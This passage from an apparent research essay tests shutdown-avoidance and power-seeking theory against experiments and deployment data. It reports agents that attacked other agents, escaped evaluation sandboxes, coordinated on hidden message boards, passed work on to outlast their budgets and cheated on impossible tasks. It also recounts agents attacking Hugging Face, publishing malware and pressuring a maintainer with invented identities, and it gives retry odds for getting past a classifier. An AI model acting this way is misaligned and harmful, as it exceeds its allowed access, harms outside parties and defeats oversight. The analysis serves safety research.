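All the percentages are multiples of one-sixth, which suggests that each entry comes from six runs. If so, GPT-4o obeyed in all six runs on the safe path and in two of six on the lethal one. A gap that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Across all eight models, obedience fell from 45 of 48 runs on the safe path to 31 of 48 on the lethal one.

Masumori and Ikegami interpret this as self-preservation overriding the task. But the models that always obeyed on the lethal path advanced about 7 steps on average, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe path, which suggests that they died on the way. If no agent could reach the treasure through the poison, refusing to enter didn't sacrifice the task. An agent that cared only about the treasure would have been indifferent between entering and refusing, so the refusals could reflect either a preference for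 living or a judgement that the order was pointless. Testing a lethal path on which the agent reached the treasure before dying would distinguish these explanations.

Another of their experiments changed the wording but not the options. Two agents stood side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere, and either could share energy or kill the other and take its energy. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of runs, but in 17% when the prompt presented the situation as a game. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate fell from 50% to 0%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%. The other five models never attacked under either wording, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in most runs.

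Calling the situation a game adds no state or action, so the theorems would give the same answer for both wordings unless the word changes which goal the model pursues or which concepts it uses to plan. The exact rates are uncertain with so few runs, but the result suggests that when an experiment compares two menus, their descriptions have to match as closely as possible. Otherwise the experiment may measure the effect of the wording.

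### Experiments that would test the counting

Gomez compared agents with and without a particular option, and Masumori and Ikegami compared safe and dangerous versions of an option. The theorems concern the number of different outcomes a choice can lead to, which neither study varied.

One could test this by giving a model an ordinary task and a notice that it will be shut down unless it acts, then varying how many further jobs it could do if it stayed on. If models valued each job independently, as they would under random goals, the counting rule predicts that they would avoid shutdown half the time with one job available and 90% of the time with nine. If a model cared only about its assigned task, or about doing what its operator asked, the number of jobs would make no difference. One could also test the same assumption by varying the number of "off" options the agent can choose between.

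Assigning the goals by instruction would be less informative. A researcher could give a model each of the six possible preference orderings of ghost, apple and cherry and count how often it chose to survive. A model that followed its instructions would survive under four of the six, which the researcher could work out without running it. The open question is what a model values when its instructions don't determine its choice.

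The length of a step is also easy to vary. The same agent could do the same job either by regaining control after every tool call or by launching one script that runs to the end and then stops the machine. If the prompts described both jobs in the same words and the agent avoided the stop less often with the script, that would show that the number of decision points affects a real agent's behavior.

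Varying whether shutdown is reversible would help show whether models respond only to which option is better or also to how much better it is. A researcher could tell a model in some runs that its shutdown is permanent and in others that a restart is 99% likely. If models resisted both equally often, their behaviour would fit the theorems' count, which considers only which option is better. If they resisted permanent shutdown far more often, the size of the loss would matter too.

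## Do permissions, sandboxes and tool limits leave deployed agents with few options?

Companies restrict deployed AI agents in ways such as withholding a tool, running the agent in a sandbox (an isolated computer), or making it stop after a set number of steps. In an environment model, these restrictions prune actions, transitions or states, so the agent can reach fewer futures. Because the theorems get their majorities by counting futures, enough pruning removes the tendency to avoid shutdown. However, the majority hardly shrinks until almost no futures are left.

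### Cutting 999 outcomes to one

Suppose a patient agent can shut down, or stay on and settle in one of n outcomes. If the n + 1 rewards are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, then by the counting rule staying on is best for a fraction n/(n+1) of goals.

| Outcomes left if the agent stays on | Goals favouring staying on | The same, if staying on costs 0.2 in average reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
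| 999 | 99.9% | 80% |
| 99 | 99% | 79% |
| 9 | 90% | 70% |
| 3 | 75% | 55% |
| 1 | 50% | 32% |

Pruning 999 outcomes to 9 removes 99% of what the agent could bring about but lowers the share by only ten points. Pruning the remaining 9 to 1 lowers it by another forty. In the last column, the agent has to give something up to keep running, such as time on its task. That loss matters more when few outcomes are left, so pruning works better if the agent also loses something by resisting shutdown.

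The three usual kinds of restriction shrink the model in different ways. Removing an action takes away only the outcomes that no other action leads to. Suppose an agent has a web browser that can bring about five of its nine outcomes and a command line that can bring about seven, with three in common. Without the browser, the agent can still bring about seven outcomes, and staying on is better for 88% of goals.

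Making a state unreachable is more effective, because it works whatever the agent does. If 990 of the 999 outcomes require the internet, cutting the connection leaves nine. But every route has to be closed, since a single open one makes all 990 outcomes reachable again. If a sandbox has twenty possible routes out and engineers have an independent 99% chance of closing each one, the chance that they close them all is about 82%.

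Ending the episode after a fixed number of steps removes the outcomes that take longer to reach and makes the remaining ones worth less. Suppose γ is 0.99, the agent can start its best job on the next step, and the machine switches off after ten steps. Those ten steps carry about 10% of the total weight. For a goal that gives 0.9 to the job and 0.4 to Off, avoiding an immediate shutdown gains about 0.05, compared with 0.5 without the time limit. The agent still prefers the job, so the number of goals that favor avoiding shutdown doesn't change. A time limit therefore mostly reduces how much an agent would sacrifice to keep running, unless the agent can extend the session or leave work for a later one.

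### Asking for more access

Many permission systems let an agent ask a person for something it lacks. Suppose a company has pruned an agent down to one job inside a sandbox, so that staying on and shutting down are each best for half of all goals. The company then adds an action that requests wider access, and approval opens up nine further outcomes. Staying on is now best for 10/11 of goals, or 91%. How many goals favour asking depends on what happens next:

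| What happens when the agent asks | Goals for which asking is best |
| --- | --- |
| The agent has no way to ask | 0% |
| The person always agrees | 82% |
| The person agrees half the time, and a refusal costs nothing | 82% |
| The person agrees half the time, and a refusal ends the session | 61% |
| The person agrees one time in ten, and a refusal ends the session | 45% |
| The person always agrees, but approval opens only one further outcome | 33% |

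The company installed the permission system to reduce the agent's options, but the system has become a bottleneck like Cash in the shopping example. It remains one even if requests are often refused, as long as the agent can return to what it was doing after a refusal. Granting only the permissions that one task needs helps more, because the agent can then reach far fewer options through the system.

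Real agents regularly ask for access. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic used Claude to sort 500,000 completed turns of Claude Code, its coding agent, by why the agent stopped. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. In 12% of cases it stopped to request missing credentials or access, and in 11% to get approval before acting. These requests are poor evidence of a drive for power, because an agent that has to publish a website needs the server password, and an agent that stops to ask leaves the decision to a person. The 82% in the table is a share of all possible goals, whereas Claude Code is usually working on a task its user chose.

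Users can also turn off the approval requirement. Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, but people with fewer than 50 sessions turn on full automatic approval in about 20% of them, and by 750 sessions the figure is over 40%. The agent then has no reason to seek approval, just as no goal required Cash when every purchase was free. Experienced users interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They have partly replaced one kind of pruning with another, since they no longer check each action but are more likely to end the episode.

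Some companies use software instead of a person to approve agents' actions. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, reports that a classifier reviews only a small share of its agents' actions, because lists of approved commands or a sandbox already cover many of the others. Its engineers also looked for cases where the classifier gave different answers to the same request, such as allowing it six times and blocking it four. An action that a filter blocks at random four times in ten still belongs in the action set of a formal model. If the agent can try again and the tries are independent, the action gets through within three tries 94% of the time.

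### What deployed agents can do

An agent's options depend on more than its language model. Anthropic describes four layers of an agent, including the model, the tools and the surrounding program, and notes that the same agent can access different data on a corporate laptop than on a personal phone. A model of the agent's environment therefore has to include its tools, the machine it runs on, what that machine connects to and whose accounts the agent uses.

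*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) gives a rough picture of how companies set these limits. It draws on a survey of 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had agents in deployment, and interviews with 20 teams. According to *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), which summarises the results, 68% of production agents take at most ten steps before a person has to intervene, and 74% depend mainly on people to evaluate their work. Practitioners named reliability as their biggest problem and deliberately limited their agents' autonomy.

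Anthropic's figures cover more activity but only one provider. They come from 998,481 individual tool calls, made by customers' agents through the company's public interface, and from sessions of Claude Code:

| What Anthropic measured | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Tool calls from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions | 80% |
| Tool calls with a person apparently involved in some way | 73% |
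| Actions that appear irreversible, such as emailing a customer | 0.8% |
| Tool calls for software engineering | nearly 50% |
| Median length of a Claude Code turn | about 45 seconds |
| Length exceeded by one turn in a thousand, January 2026 | over 45 minutes |

Finance, sales and customer service each make up at most a few per cent of the calls. One group of calls involved trading cryptocurrency for profit. It scored 7.7 for autonomy and 2.2 for risk on Anthropic's ten-point scales. But Anthropic can't tell whether the trades were real, and suspects that many of the riskiest-looking calls were tests.

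### Narrow, short and reversible

On this evidence, the typical deployed agent looks very little like the agent in the theorems. It works for less than a minute, then stops and gives its result to someone who can reject it.

Reversibility matters even more than the number of tools. Suppose a coding agent can write thousands of programs, but its user reviews the work and can undo all of it. Only what the user decides to keep will last. If nothing the agent does affects that decision, a fully patient agent has no reason to avoid shutdown. A real agent does affect the decision, by writing a better or worse program, but that is the influence the user wants it to have.

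Ending a session is also quite different from entering Off, because the user can start another in a moment. An agent gains little by avoiding a shutdown that is almost certain to be temporary. Claude Code doesn't seem to try to keep control either. On complex tasks, it stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and more than twice as often as it does on the simplest tasks.

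Companies also add protections that don't appear in a list of tools. After an incident in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model would break into computer infrastructure during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the rate of this behavior can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and surrounding program that ChatGPT customers get.

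This case has weaknesses, though none of them shows that deployed agents are seeking power. A limit of ten steps doesn't by itself leave an agent with few options, because even a short list of actions can allow millions of ten-step sequences. Such an agent has few options only if most of those sequences lead to similar outcomes, or if a person has to approve actions with lasting effects.

Anthropic also classified each tool call separately. If 0.8% of calls are irreversible and calls are independent, a run of 10 calls has an 8% chance of including an irreversible one, and a run of 100 has a 55% chance. Irreversible calls are probably concentrated in certain kinds of work, so most long runs may contain none. But a series of individually reversible calls can also have an irreversible result, which an analysis of single calls would miss. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't reconstruct the longer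 sequences of calls.

People were involved in 87% of agents' tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, because approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. The longest turns nearly doubled in length between October 2025 and January 2026, although they shortened a little afterwards. The increase was smooth across Anthropic's model releases, which suggests that users were giving more freedom to models that could already have used it. Anthropic calls the gap between what models can handle and what people let them do a "deployment overhang".

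If companies restrict agents mainly because the agents are unreliable, they will probably loosen the restrictions as agents improve. Today's narrow deployments are good evidence about the options agents had at the time of the surveys, which predate the models involved in the incidents below, but weaker evidence about the options agents will have in the next few years.

### The intended map and the real one

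All of these figures describe restrictions as companies set them up or as they appear in request logs. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, each disclosed that agents in cybersecurity tests had reached places the designers never meant them to affect. Anthropic's account is *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and AISI's is *Incident Report*.

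| Whose test | What the designers intended | What the agents reached |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Separate sandboxes that could install software but not use the internet or contact other agents | Each other, the internet, parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face |
| Anthropic | A simulated network with no internet connection | The internet and the systems of three real organisations |
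| AISI | A simulated network, plus the live internet for downloading tools | A public software project, the people who maintain it, and accounts that other agents had left behind |

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the agents behaved. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

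A model of the test environment as OpenAI designed it would have given each agent a separate map, but in the real environment the maps were connected. This connection also weakened the time limits, which were supposed to end each agent's work. When one agent was running low on its budget, it passed its notes to another that had the same task and far more budget left, so the work continued after the first agent's run ended as planned.

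The agents' actual options had differed from the intended ones for some time. The earliest message OpenAI has found dates from 12 May, and an internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access later that month. The people who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know what those observations meant. They rebuilt the affected service, which also wiped the messages, but the agents had a new board by 8 July. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to uncover the rest, more than a week after agents first got into Hugging Face's systems.

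Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs after OpenAI's disclosure and found unauthorised access to real organisations in six of them, four of which affected the same organisation. Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside partner had left the connection open, so the model could reach states it had been told were unreachable. The false instruction also changed what the models believed, probably for the worse, because those that came across real systems took them for part of the simulation.

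Anthropic's tests involved three versions of the environment, which were the one the designers intended, the one that existed and the one the agent believed it was in. The models responded differently to signs that their beliefs about the environment were wrong. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company, and continued. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility, but convinced itself again that everything was simulated. It then published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model, the newest of the three, stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' training.

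AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, so no sandbox failed, and it switched off the filters that normally block misuse. It ran one challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations, spread across 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several identities to put pressure on the maintainer, who refused to approve it.

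Like the person who grants access in the table above, that maintainer was a gateway, so an agent trying to get its code accepted had a reason to influence the maintainer. AISI observes that in several cases only someone's vigilance prevented a worse result. Its investigation found no real-world harm.

Omitting a route out of the sandbox from a model distorts some of the theorems' numbers far more than others. Suppose a company believes that an agent can only shut down or do one of nine jobs in its sandbox, but an open route leads to 990 further outcomes. Including that route raises the share of goals that favour staying on only from 90% to 99.9%, but it raises the share that favour leaving the sandbox from 0% to 99%. The company's model would be nearly right about whether the agent would resist shutdown, but almost completely wrong about whether it would stay in the sandbox.

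### What the agents were after

None of this shows that most goals favour power, because the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face were all trying to get a passing score on tasks from the same benchmark. Most were also copies of a single internal research model. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the investigation, estimates that a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

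METR had AI systems sort the reasons that 100 of the agents gave, in their written reasoning, for joining the attack. The agents came from the hour when the most joined, and each could have several reasons:

| Reason for joining | Agents, out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Information about the program that scored their work, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials more broadly | 66 |
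| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

For about 60% of the agents, the main reason was to understand or obtain the scoring program, and for about 30% it was to find solutions or other agents' records. METR didn't have time to check closely how it had sorted the reasons, so the exact figures may be off.

The 66 agents with a broader interest in infrastructure and credentials come closest here to what Bostrom described. OpenAI also found that some agents had stopped reasoning about their own tasks and were collecting access that might be useful to the group. So the agents did treat access as a means, and agents with different software to exploit sought much the same access. But Bostrom meant convergence between agents with different final goals, and these agents differed only in which task they had to solve for the same kind of score.

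Some of their behaviour doesn't fit the usual picture of an agent that tries to stay on. Agents repeatedly volunteered to risk their own tasks, or to end their runs early, so that others could learn about the scorer. Others persuaded one agent to finish while it still had a very large budget left. An agent that valued continuing to run above everything else wouldn't have agreed. These agents seem to have valued running only while it helped their own score or the group's.

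Many of them already had the right flag, which they had worked out by cheating, but they also wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so they could have submitted the flag and passed. An agent with the same goal that knew its environment and acted optimally, as the theorems assume, would have had no use for Hugging Face.

AISI's figures allow a comparison in which the available options stayed roughly the same while the model changed:

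| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) |
| The five others | 44 | 0 |

All seven models had a live internet connection and the same kind of challenge. If the number of reachable outcomes were enough to produce this behaviour, it should have appeared more evenly across the models. The comparison is imperfect, because AISI set up the task incorrectly in some runs, which led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed without going out of bounds, and because less capable models may have been unable to do what Mythos 5 did. Still, the result is consistent with OpenAI's hundredfold drop, which came from changing a model's instructions and surrounding program.

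The tests also made such behaviour more likely than usual, because all three organisations had asked their agents to break into something and had removed protections that customers' agents normally have. AISI has no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. But most of Anthropic's 141,006 runs may never have offered a route to a real system, so finding such behaviour in only six doesn't mean that agents left alone with an open connection behave well 99.996% of the time.

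### Tasks with no honest way to succeed

Task difficulty seems to explain more about the July incident than the number of options does. METR found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had a task that was impossible as set. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. OpenAI reports that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. A task in that group was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one of the other 700.

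This argument doesn't require counting goals. Suppose a pass is worth 1 to the agent and anything else is worth 0. If the honest route has a 30% chance of success, a forbidden route is worth taking only if it has a higher chance than that. If the honest route has no chance, a forbidden route with any chance of success is worth taking. Pruning can make this worse, because a restriction that removes the last honest way to finish a task but leaves a forbidden one open gives the agent a reason to take the forbidden one.

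One remedy is to add an outcome. If an agent earned 0.3 for reporting that its task was impossible, a forbidden route would again need a better than 30% chance of success to be worth trying. OpenAI says it is expanding training that rewards models for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely. METR's findings suggest why that could help. Across about 1,300 transcripts, it found only three to six in which an agent even considered alerting a human, and none in which it did. Some agents wrote that they had no one to tell, although they hadn't looked for a way to report. Gomez's coding agents cheated less once they had a tool for reporting faulty tests, which also suggests that a reporting option helps.

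This remedy has limits. In some of AISI's runs, the agent targeted real people and organisations even though it had everything it needed to solve the challenge as intended.
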